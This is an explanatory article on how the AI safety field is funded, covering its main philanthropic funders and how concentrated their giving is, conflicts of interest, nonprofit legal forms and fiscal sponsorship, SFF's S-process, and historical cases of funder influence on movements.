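# Founding AI safety organisations with movement money: sponsors, independence and conflicts of interest

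## Who pays for AI safety organisations, and what would make them independent?

AI safety organisations are research institutes, policy groups, training programmes and testing bodies that work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most started with grants from a small community of donors who already took those risks seriously, and many of their founders and staff came from the same community. This is movement funding, in which donors who share a social movement's beliefs fund organisations that its members start and staff. The same community helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (companies that build the most capable AI models). Some of its donors now hold shares in a lab that their grantees study, test or lobby about, which raises the question of how far anyone can rely on the grantees' judgements.

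The movement is effective altruism (EA), which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early giving went largely to global health, but it took up AI risk years before most governments or foundations did. It overlaps with a looser group of people who worried about advanced AI for their own reasons, many of whom met on the forum LessWrong. The two groups share employers, friends and funders, though many people in both avoid calling themselves effective altruists. A commenter on the forum post *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that being "an EA funder" is a matter of degree, so any total for the movement's giving depends on which funders are counted.

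### The main funders

The largest fortune in the field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who has led their philanthropy since 2011. In late 2025 Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal wealth at $11 billion, with roughly $10 billion more already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which recommends almost all of their grants. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the effective altruism label "has a lot of baggage" but that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

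AI is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, and its share is growing fast. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. A single 2026 grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation named Resolution, was nearly as large as the 2024 total. Coefficient also has donors other than Good Ventures, which is funded by one couple. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), these other donors provided more than $200 million of its 2025 total for all causes, which was over $1 billion.

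Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly directs other people's money, by advising large donors and running its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is mainly a vehicle for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes an unusual procedure. Twelve outside recommenders estimated the value of each additional dollar to each applicant, Tallinn specified how much to defer to each recommender, and software combined their estimates with his preferences. He could then adjust the results. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn.

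Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It does not seek donations, and it also invests for profit in the areas it funds. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has weaker ties to the movement. It funds academic science in general, and most of its AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses and faster progress rather than safety.

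Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running tally of these funders and the smaller ones. The figures below come from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as it stood on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Whose money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
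| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
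| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individual and institutional donors | $1.2M | $4M |

Moskovitz's money funds at least part of four of the thirteen rows. He paid $29.03 million of SFF's main 2026 round, while Tallinn paid $34.10 million. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a newer fund with a similar procedure, and Coefficient, which gave $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026.

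### How concentrated the money is

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million. Coefficient's $409 million is 72% of that, and Longview, in second place, has less than 11%. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each participant's squared share, which runs from nearly 0 for many tiny participants to 1 for a monopoly. Here the index is 0.54, of which Coefficient contributes 0.52 (0.72²). Funding split equally between about 1.9 funders (1 ÷ 0.54) would be just as concentrated. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated. Grants are not a market in that sense, but an applicant whom Coefficient turns down has few places to go for a similar sum.

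In 2026, the total is expected to rise to about $1.85 billion, while Coefficient's share drops to 54% and the index falls to 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. Part of that change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is a stake in a lab. Without the foundation, Coefficient would still supply 62%. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

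These numbers are rough, and some are guesses. The bulletin takes the Tactical Opportunities Fund's total from the grants database of Manifund, which describes such totals as best guesses for funders that do not report. Macroscopic's $100 million for 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes, including animal welfare. The bulletin also counts some money twice, once when Coefficient gives it to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on, and it omits grants that are never publicly listed. By November 2026, Coefficient's two relevant fund pages showed about $287 million in grants for the year, far below the $1 billion it expected to commit, and did not list the Resolution grant.

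Other ways of counting give Coefficient a smaller share. Its share falls to 69% if the bulletin's sum of two fund pages is replaced with Coefficient's own 2025 figure of $351 million, which covers a narrower set of activities. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much lower share. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would put AI safety philanthropy at $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be between 22% and 37%. This estimate rests on a rough multiple rather than a tally of donors, and the same article says that Coefficient and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field.

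The definition of safety matters even more. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a commitment concerned with who builds AI and who benefits from it. The bulletin leaves it out, along with most government spending and the labs' own safety research. If such money counts as safety funding, Coefficient is much less dominant. But the 72% is the more useful figure for a new nonprofit working on catastrophic risk, because the funders on the bulletin's list are close to the only ones it can approach.

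Counted by donor rather than by grantmaker, about 58% of the bulletin's total would have come from Good Ventures, if AI drew its proportional share of Coefficient's outside money in 2025. Few people handle these sums. Coefficient's AI teams have 43 grantmaking staff, by the bulletin's count, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

### Conflicts of interest and kinds of independence

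A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's trial, however scrupulous the judge is, so saying that someone has a conflict does not accuse them of misconduct. Public records of shareholdings, jobs or marriages can establish that a conflict exists. Showing that it influenced a decision takes further evidence, such as internal documents, testimony or a comparison with what disinterested people decided.

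In his 2025 letter, for example, Berger disclosed that his wife had joined MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, as a research manager that December. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme's forerunner in 2019, six years before she joined, so her job cannot explain why the funding began. But Berger now has a personal reason to wish MATS well, and his disclosure lets readers take that into account.

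A donor's conflict of interest can come from beliefs and reputation as well as money. A donor with shares in a lab gains when the lab prospers, and may prefer grantees who treat it leniently or support rules it can accept. A donor who has spent ten years arguing that AI could be catastrophic has a stake in that belief and in a reputation for foresight, and that stake favours grantees who find danger. The same donor can have both interests, and they can pull in opposite directions. They also call for different remedies, because selling or giving away the shares removes the financial interest but leaves the belief in place.

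Coefficient's policy on new investments addresses financial conflicts of interest. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient said it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. Tuna gave a similar reason for moving the couple's Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, telling Forbes India that they wished to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither step addresses Coefficient's interest in having its beliefs proved right. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient", and a grantee whose research made those bets look foolish would test Coefficient's tolerance in a different way.

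A sponsor is anyone whose money, shares or legal shelter an organisation depends on. The organisation is independent of that sponsor if it can reach and publish a finding that harms the sponsor without losing money, access or standing that it needs. The standard is demanding, and an organisation can meet it in one respect but not in another.

A group is financially independent if it could survive its sponsor's departure. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to make its recipients more independent. The number of donors can be misleading when donors are connected to each other or to AI companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from a safety research nonprofit, lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt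 Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. Coefficient has funded the Georgetown centre, and the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund. Astralis goes further than most, saying that no single donor dominates its pool and that it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

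An organisation can publish independently if it can release results without a sponsor's permission and without being punished afterwards. A contract can guarantee that it won't need permission, but no contract obliges a donor to renew funding. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth because he had made public statements that it found "objectionable" and contrary to its values. The dispute did not concern a finding about SFF or its donors, and a funder may reasonably decline to support someone whose conduct it strongly disapproves of. Even so, a grantee lost funding that had already been announced because of what he said publicly.

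Donors can fund an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety claims, but they cannot give it access to those models. The evaluator needs the lab's consent to examine a system before release, so it may fear losing that consent even if it takes no money from the lab.

Personal ties are the hardest to remove in a community this small. Two of SFF's named recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit for which the same round recommended $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from a separate panel that included neither man, while their own panel contributed $46,000. This was a conflict of interest, but the figures show no sign that it influenced the funding. Similar overlaps occur throughout the field. For example, JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities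 Fund, also advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

### The legal forms

AI safety organisations often use one of four American legal forms, and the choice affects what a sponsor can do and what outsiders can see. A public charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, can offer donors a tax deduction. It may lobby only within limits and may not support political candidates. It must normally get about a third of its support from the public, and a private foundation's gifts count towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity with one large backer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a reputational one, to look for others.

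An advocacy nonprofit, under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections. Its donors generally get no tax deduction, and it does not have to name them publicly. Some groups run both a charity and an advocacy nonprofit. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for its separate Action Fund.

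A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when paying in and can later recommend grants, but the charity legally owns the money and makes the grants. Moskovitz and Tuna use such accounts alongside their foundation, Good Ventures, so its tax filings do not show everything they give. The charity's filings list its grants but not which donor recommended them.

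A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It can sell shares, so its backers may earn a return as well as support a cause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as are Seldon Labs and Ulyssean, two small recipients in SFF's 2025 round.

Many of the newest projects have no legal form of their own. In the same round, a charity named Ashgro is repeatedly listed as the recipient for small research groups. In this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity takes in a new project's money and accepts legal responsibility for it.

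## How is a safety organisation started with a movement's money?

Most new AI safety organisations begin without a legal entity or board of their own. Someone known in the community gets a small grant, and a host charity receives the money and employs the team. If the work goes well, a larger funder pays for the next year or two, and eventually the project incorporates and appoints its own directors. Many organisations skip or reorder these steps, and the oldest ones began before this system existed.

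### The early patrons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided much of its early money. The PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel became a major donor from 2006, and Jaan Tallinn followed later. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. Its donors could judge the project by talking to Yudkowsky. They could also stop giving whenever they liked, and few others at the time would have replaced them.

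Tallinn, himself a patron, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and two others. In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the institute. That summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. This was an early case of regranting, in which a donor gives a budget to another person or organisation and lets them choose the recipients.

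### The first small grant

A first grant often depends on one person's opinion of the founder. In March 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations from effective altruists, gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new charity offering administrative and technical help to researchers. Andrew Critch, BERI's founder, had asked for $50,000. The grantmaker explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) that the idea made sense, that he knew Critch and thought him capable of carrying it out, and that he could check in a year or two whether it had helped. He "did not check much" whether someone else would have paid. The grant was all the money the fund had at the time, and the rest of the $50,000 came from another giving group and a personal donor-advised fund.

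Such light checking is defensible for a small grant, since a thorough investigation could cost nearly as much as the grant itself. But it favours people grantmakers already know, because an equally able stranger would have had to supply evidence that Critch did not need.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more organised way of making quick grants. Individuals called "speculators" have their own budgets for grants outside the main rounds, a form of regranting. According to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), these speculation grants supplied about $4.8 million of the $19.9 million expected from that round. A speculation grant also guaranteed that the main round's recommenders could consider the application. If they recommended more than the original grant, SFF paid the difference. If they recommended less, the recipient kept the original grant. AI Safety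 Info, for example, kept $60,000 although the recommendation was $47,000.

Regranting can make a group's funding look more diverse than it is. The same round recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which both regrant money. A project with grants from SFF, a speculator and one of those funds has persuaded three sets of people to support it, but all three grants may include some of Tallinn's money.

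### The host charity

*SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) arranges grants to existing charities. A project that is not yet a charity therefore needs one to receive the money on its behalf, which is called fiscal sponsorship. This arrangement also lets American donors to the project claim a tax deduction, since they too must give to a charity to get one.

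Northeastern Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common models. In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes a programme of the host, and its staff become the host's employees. In a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the host receives the donations and grants them to a project that remains a separate entity. According to NNFS's *Fiscal Sponsorship Guidelines for Pre Approved Grant Relationship*, the project handles its own taxes and liabilities, while the host makes sure the project spends the money as the grant proposal described. A guide from the City of Chicago also lists ownership of the project's intellectual property among the main differences between the models.

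| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Pre-approved grant (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the project | Part of the host | Separate entity |
| Who employs the staff | The host | The project |
| Who is liable | The host | Mainly the project |
| Who owns the work | Usually the host, until an agreement transfers it | Usually the project, though an agreement can share ownership |

A programme's host can be the legal employer of the people who run it. BERI hosted MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, before 2024, and Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists MATS co-director Ryan Kidd among BERI's own paid staff for 2023.

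Hosts usually promise not to interfere. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit close to effective altruism, says that founders of the projects it hosts keep their autonomy and decision-making authority, while it provides operational support and "fiduciary oversight". A host can still refuse a hire or an expense that a founder wants, because it must make sure that the money serves its charitable purposes and, under Model A, is responsible for the project's contracts and conduct. It may also be held responsible for past grants, as happened to host charities when the crypto exchange FTX failed.

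Donors may also have less control than they think. METR, which tests advanced AI models, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. While METR was still part of the centre, the centre's *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)* stated that it expected to spend gifts on METR but that all donations through the page were unrestricted. Donors giving more than $10,000 could ask for a restriction, while smaller donors could rely only on the centre's stated intention.

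Hosts charge either a fixed fee or, as New Media Rights explains, a percentage of donations. American hosts commonly charge 5% to 15%. At 10%, a project with a $1.5 million grant would pay $150,000. CS&S's *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* lists what one host provides in return, including insurance, tax filings, audited accounts, legal review of contracts and support for work visas. The host also deals with the one-third rule on public support. A new project with one large donor might struggle to meet that rule alone, but inside a host its income counts as part of a larger total.

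Hosts also select projects. According to Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, the nonprofit received 71 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship after starting its programme in July 2022 and supported 12 projects. Rethink Priorities expected the seven projects it sponsored or incubated in 2024 to spend $6.45 million that year. A founder it turns down can look for another host, and a host is much easier to replace than a funder as large as Coefficient Giving. The *Founder Toolkit*, a guide for people starting AI safety organisations, lists the Players Philanthropy Fund, a generalist host with more than 600 projects.

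### The larger grant

With a host in place, a project can accept enough money to pay a full team. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, launched in London in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers and some starter funding. It told donors that their gifts would legally go to its host, Rethink Priorities, which would assign the full amount to Apollo. The group estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year and could use $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, recommended a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). The grant covered the first-year gap, but the more ambitious plan depended on other donors and later decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* records a further $2,178,700.

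MATS grew through separate grants to BERI, several of them for a single cohort of trainees. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* records a grant of $1,008,127 for the second cohort in April 2022. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2,047,268 for the third cohort and $428,942 for the fourth. In November 2023, it recommended another $2,641,368, bringing the total to $6.1 million in about 19 months. Paying by cohort lets a funder see results before committing more, which is sensible for an untested programme. But the programme must then win its largest funder's approval again every few months, and the funder can end it by not renewing.

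### How the S-process divides money

SFF distributes most of its money through the S-process, short for "simulation process", which Critch designed with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the community's LessWrong forum. Recommenders draw curves estimating how much each additional dollar is worth to an applicant. The curves generally fall, because an organisation's first $100,000 may keep it running while the tenth $100,000 adds little. The funder draws similar curves to set how far he defers to each recommender.

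In a simplified example, two recommenders, Ada and Ben, assess three applicants for a funder with $300,000 to give in blocks of $100,000. The table shows how highly each recommender values each block.

| Applicant | Ada: first block | Ada: second block | Ben: first block | Ben: second block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Suppose the funder is distributing three blocks of $100,000. The funder values letting Ada direct her first block at 10, her second at 7 and her third at 4, and values letting Ben direct his first at 8 and his second at 5. The three highest values are 10, 8 and 7, so Ada directs two blocks and Ben directs one. Ada gives her first block to applicant X. Ben gives his to Z, which he values at 9. Ada values a second block for X at 6 and a first block for Y at 7, so she gives her second block to Y. X, Y and Z each receive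 $100,000.

If SFF averaged the two recommenders' numbers instead, X would get $200,000, Y would get $100,000 and Z would get nothing. The three highest averages are 8 for X's first block, 6.5 for Y's first and 5.5 for X's second, while Z's first block averages 4.5. The S-process funds Z because one recommender is enthusiastic, even though the other sees no value in it. SFF intends this, and says its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

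The pattern was the same in 2024, when three panels of recommenders worked in parallel. The "Freedom" panel recommended $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the main panel recommended $71,000 and the "Fairness" panel nothing. SFF also added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves, which contributed another $82,000. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they object to, as two did for the Charter Cities Institute, but the grant can still go ahead.

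Even with this division of labour, the funder can change who gets the money. In the example, if he had valued Ben's first block at 3 instead of 8, Ada would have directed all the money and Z would have received nothing. Survival and Flourishing Fund funders also agree on who the recommenders will be and make the final decision on whether to follow the results. The S-process gives applicants several chances to find a supporter, but they still depend on the person whose money it distributes.

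### Leaving the host

A project that incorporates gets its own directors, who control its money and can dismiss its chief executive. It also takes on the payroll, contracts and legal risks that its host used to carry.

METR's separation from its host was relatively simple because the host was also its parent organisation. According to METR's *Updates*, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team announced in September 2023 that it would leave. In December it took the name METR and said it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. Emma Abele became executive director the following April, and Beth Barnes, who had led the team, became head of research. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees.

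MATS has been an independent charity since 2024. It publishes its bylaws, conflict of interest policy and dated donations in *Financial Transparency*. BERI sent it $1.5 million in four payments between January and June 2024, probably money BERI had been holding for the programme. MATS still depends financially on Coefficient and Good Ventures, which provided $20.0 million (96%) of the $20.9 million in cash donations it lists for 2025. It now has its own board, but the board could not replace most of the budget if one funder left.

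Apollo chose a different legal form. At its launch it planned to leave Rethink Priorities within 6 to 12 months and had not decided whether to become a nonprofit or a company with a social purpose. It was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives" of selling its services, and said philanthropic or public money would ideally cover all its costs. More than two and a half years later, in January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve, and wanted to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Its first investors included Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants for AI safety.

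Apollo Research's conversion to a company raised the question of who owned the research that donors had paid for. American law bars a charity from handing assets to a private company for less than they are worth. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo said it had always told foundations that it might become a company, and it had publicly raised the possibility in its 2023 launch announcement, so its donors could take the risk into account. Terms for intellectual property differ between hosts, and projects leaving CS&S take theirs with them.

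Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. The company plans to add a second such seat if the board grows to six. The mission director can object and ask for information, but the other two directors can outvote him.

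### When staff leave to start a company

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and forecasts its effects, spent its early years under Rethink Priorities' sponsorship. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient gave the nonprofit about $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025. In April 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that would build training environments and tests to help AI automate all work.

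Many people in the movement saw this as a betrayal. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W feared that, as with Anthropic, people with ties to effective altruism would start a company that makes AI more capable. According to All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers*, Habryka thought the move appeared to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing to more capable AI. Epoch had already been criticised for not being more open about OpenAI's funding of one of its benchmarks.

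The complaint was that donors worried about AI had paid for the knowledge and reputations behind a business meant to speed it up. Barnett replied that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that none of the philanthropic money he had received supported it. He said it did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary had contained no mention of slowing AI down, and he thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to a past employer's donors. He had argued publicly against slowing AI for years, so he had not hidden his views from the donors.

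Some critics answered that an obligation could be temporary. Governments often restrict what officials may do soon after leaving office, partly so that they don't appear to profit from public service. Another critic worried about the effect on hiring. A forecasting group benefits from employing people who doubt that AI is dangerous, but funders may hesitate to support such groups if the doubters leave to build AI.

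The public record supports only part of the complaint. Movement money helped pay for the founders' work at Epoch, where they gained skills, contacts and standing. Barnett's critics offered no evidence that Mechanize had received grant money or used Epoch's private data, although one pointed out that his use of the word "meaningful" left room for exceptions. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good and acknowledges that some of its projects may advance the technology, so it was not an advocacy group that had changed sides.

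Coefficient had little control over any of this. A grant agreement can restrict how an organisation spends money, but it does not bind employees after they resign. Apollo had to buy its research because property was moving from a charity to a company, whereas the Mechanize founders could take their expertise with them for free. Coefficient could still have stopped funding Epoch, but it gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch therefore kept its main funder after the departures, though the payments do not show that Coefficient approved of Mechanize.

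## How can a funder shape an organisation without giving orders?

A funder can influence an organisation without attaching conditions to a grant or asking for anything. Staff who depend on one donor try to work out what it wants, and may drop ideas they expect it to dislike. The donor's choices also help determine which groups survive. People who move between jobs at funders, grantees and labs take their views and friendships with them. All of this can happen when everyone is acting in good faith. This influence is hard to document because organisations seldom record the proposals they decided not to make.

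### Depending on one payer

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out the standard theory, resource dependence, which explains an organisation's behaviour largely by who controls the things it needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, an organisation is more dependent when the resource is more important to it, when fewer parties control that resource, and when the owner has more discretion over who gets it. AI safety grants create strong dependence in all three ways, because a research nonprofit with nothing to sell needs them to operate, most of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, and no donor has to renew a grant.

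A funder's share of a group's budget can overstate how much the group would lose if the funder left, because other funders might replace some of the money. Suppose one donor provides 80% of a group's budget. If the donor left and others replaced a quarter of that money, the group would lose 60% of its budget (0.8 × 0.75). If others replaced nine-tenths, it would lose only 8%.

Jack Lewars, founder of the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, made a similar point in 2026. He judges whether funding is too concentrated by asking whether anyone could replace a grantee's majority funder if it withdrew. He thinks the answer is often no for grantees of Coefficient and of GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities.

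Dependence shows where a funder could have influence, but not that it changed any decision. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry and colleagues, 2013) took up Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". Showing that a funder changed a decision requires evidence of what the dependent organisation would otherwise have done.

### Guessing what the payer wants

Lewars, who works within the movement, has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is some first-hand evidence that grantees try to anticipate their funder's reaction. But he names no organisation and describes no plan that changed as a result, and a sensible manager would ask the same question about any large customer. His work also extends well beyond AI safety, so the meetings may have concerned other causes.

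An American foundation and one of its grantees left much fuller records. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022) recounts that Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million in 1920 because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to give it away instead. In 1922 Baldwin set up the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund. Garland told its directors not to use promises or conditions to control the groups they supported.

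One early grantee was the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was then campaigning mainly against lynching. The Fund gave $3,365.50 to that campaign in 1922 and 1923. In the 1930s the NAACP turned to lawsuits against school segregation, which eventually led the Supreme Court to rule against it in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the Fund caused this change. She calls the process "movement capture", meaning that private funders use their money to shape a vulnerable organisation's agenda. She coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and found that in every year up to 1931 the board paid more attention to racial violence than to labour, education or voting. After that, its attention to education rose sharply.

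The Fund's own records show that in May 1929 its directors stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that they or their committees sponsored. That October, one committee proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a civil rights campaign. The smallest item in its proposed budget was $10,000 for work on lynching. By May 1930 the committee had cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits on education, railway segregation, jury discrimination and housing, and had dropped the work on racial violence. The directors approved the reduced plan by six votes to five.

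Letters from March 1930 show how the NAACP's leaders handled the negotiation. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long to supply cost estimates. White consulted James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who also sat on the Fund's board. Johnson suspected that Ernst had not yet said everything he wanted, and advised White to meet him and also press the NAACP's own plans. White asked Ernst to be specific and promised, "I will give you what you want." When he sent the draft, he said he had written it along the lines Ernst suggested and had "no pride of authorship".

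The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes that this was capture. The stock market crash had shrunk the Fund, so the grant came to barely $30,000, and the litigation took only 3% of everything the Fund ever spent. Several directors distrusted the courts, and Baldwin opposed the grant. According to Witt, the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons for turning to education. W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had asked the Fund in 1924 to pay for a study of unequal schools, and Johnson had argued that better schools would help Black workers enter the labour movement.

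Witt once argued that the NAACP had coopted the Fund. His *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025) instead describes "mutual remaking", in which labour and civil rights groups changed each other through their dealings with the Fund. *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025) likewise rejects the view that the school cases were a project of elite lawyers paid for by philanthropy.

Witt's percentages show that the campaign was a small part of the Fund's budget, but the grant mattered much more to the NAACP. Before the Fund, the NAACP had received no foundation money and no individual gift of $1,000 or more, and this was the largest donation anyone had offered it. Francis's case is strongest on the grant itself, since the letters show White fitting a proposal to a funder's wishes and the final plan left out the NAACP's main cause.

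Francis's case is weaker on why education came to dominate. In the March letters she quotes, White does not object to education as a cause, although he did protest in 1933 when the Fund's committee abandoned other issues. A lack of money did much to narrow the campaign to schools in the end. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, decided that $10,000 could not support national campaigns on both education and transport. The records establish that the funder influenced the proposal, but historians still disagree about whether the NAACP would have taken up the schools campaign anyway.

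### Choosing which groups survive

A funder can also change a movement without changing the aims of any organisation in it. In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of Black protest with data on funding for civil rights groups. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a university lecture that summarises their work, people mobilised before the outside money arrived, so foundations did not start the movement. Jenkins and Eckert also asked whether the money had coopted the movement or channelled it. A group is coopted when it gives up some of its aims in return for support. Jenkins and Eckert emphasised channelling, in which funders favour professional organisations with paid staff over looser protest groups, so the professional organisations come to make up more of the movement.

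AI safety differs from that case because most of its organisations started with grants. The NAACP could fall back on inadequate but real contributions from its members, whereas a typical AI safety nonprofit has no members. Funders in AI safety have been able to decide from the beginning which groups exist.

Good Ventures used this power in 2024, when it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, expand into new causes in the near term. It said the exits amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that its leaders were stretched too thin and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work, and that staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had not made it.

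The statement did not name the sub-causes, but several are known from later announcements and grantees' experience. In October 2025 Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds, or whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. The withdrawal also affected the community around LessWrong, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum and a conference venue. Lightcone lost access to the field's largest donor and later faced a major funding shortfall. The size of that shortfall does not show how much Lightcone lost from the withdrawal, because nobody can know how much Good Ventures would otherwise have given it.

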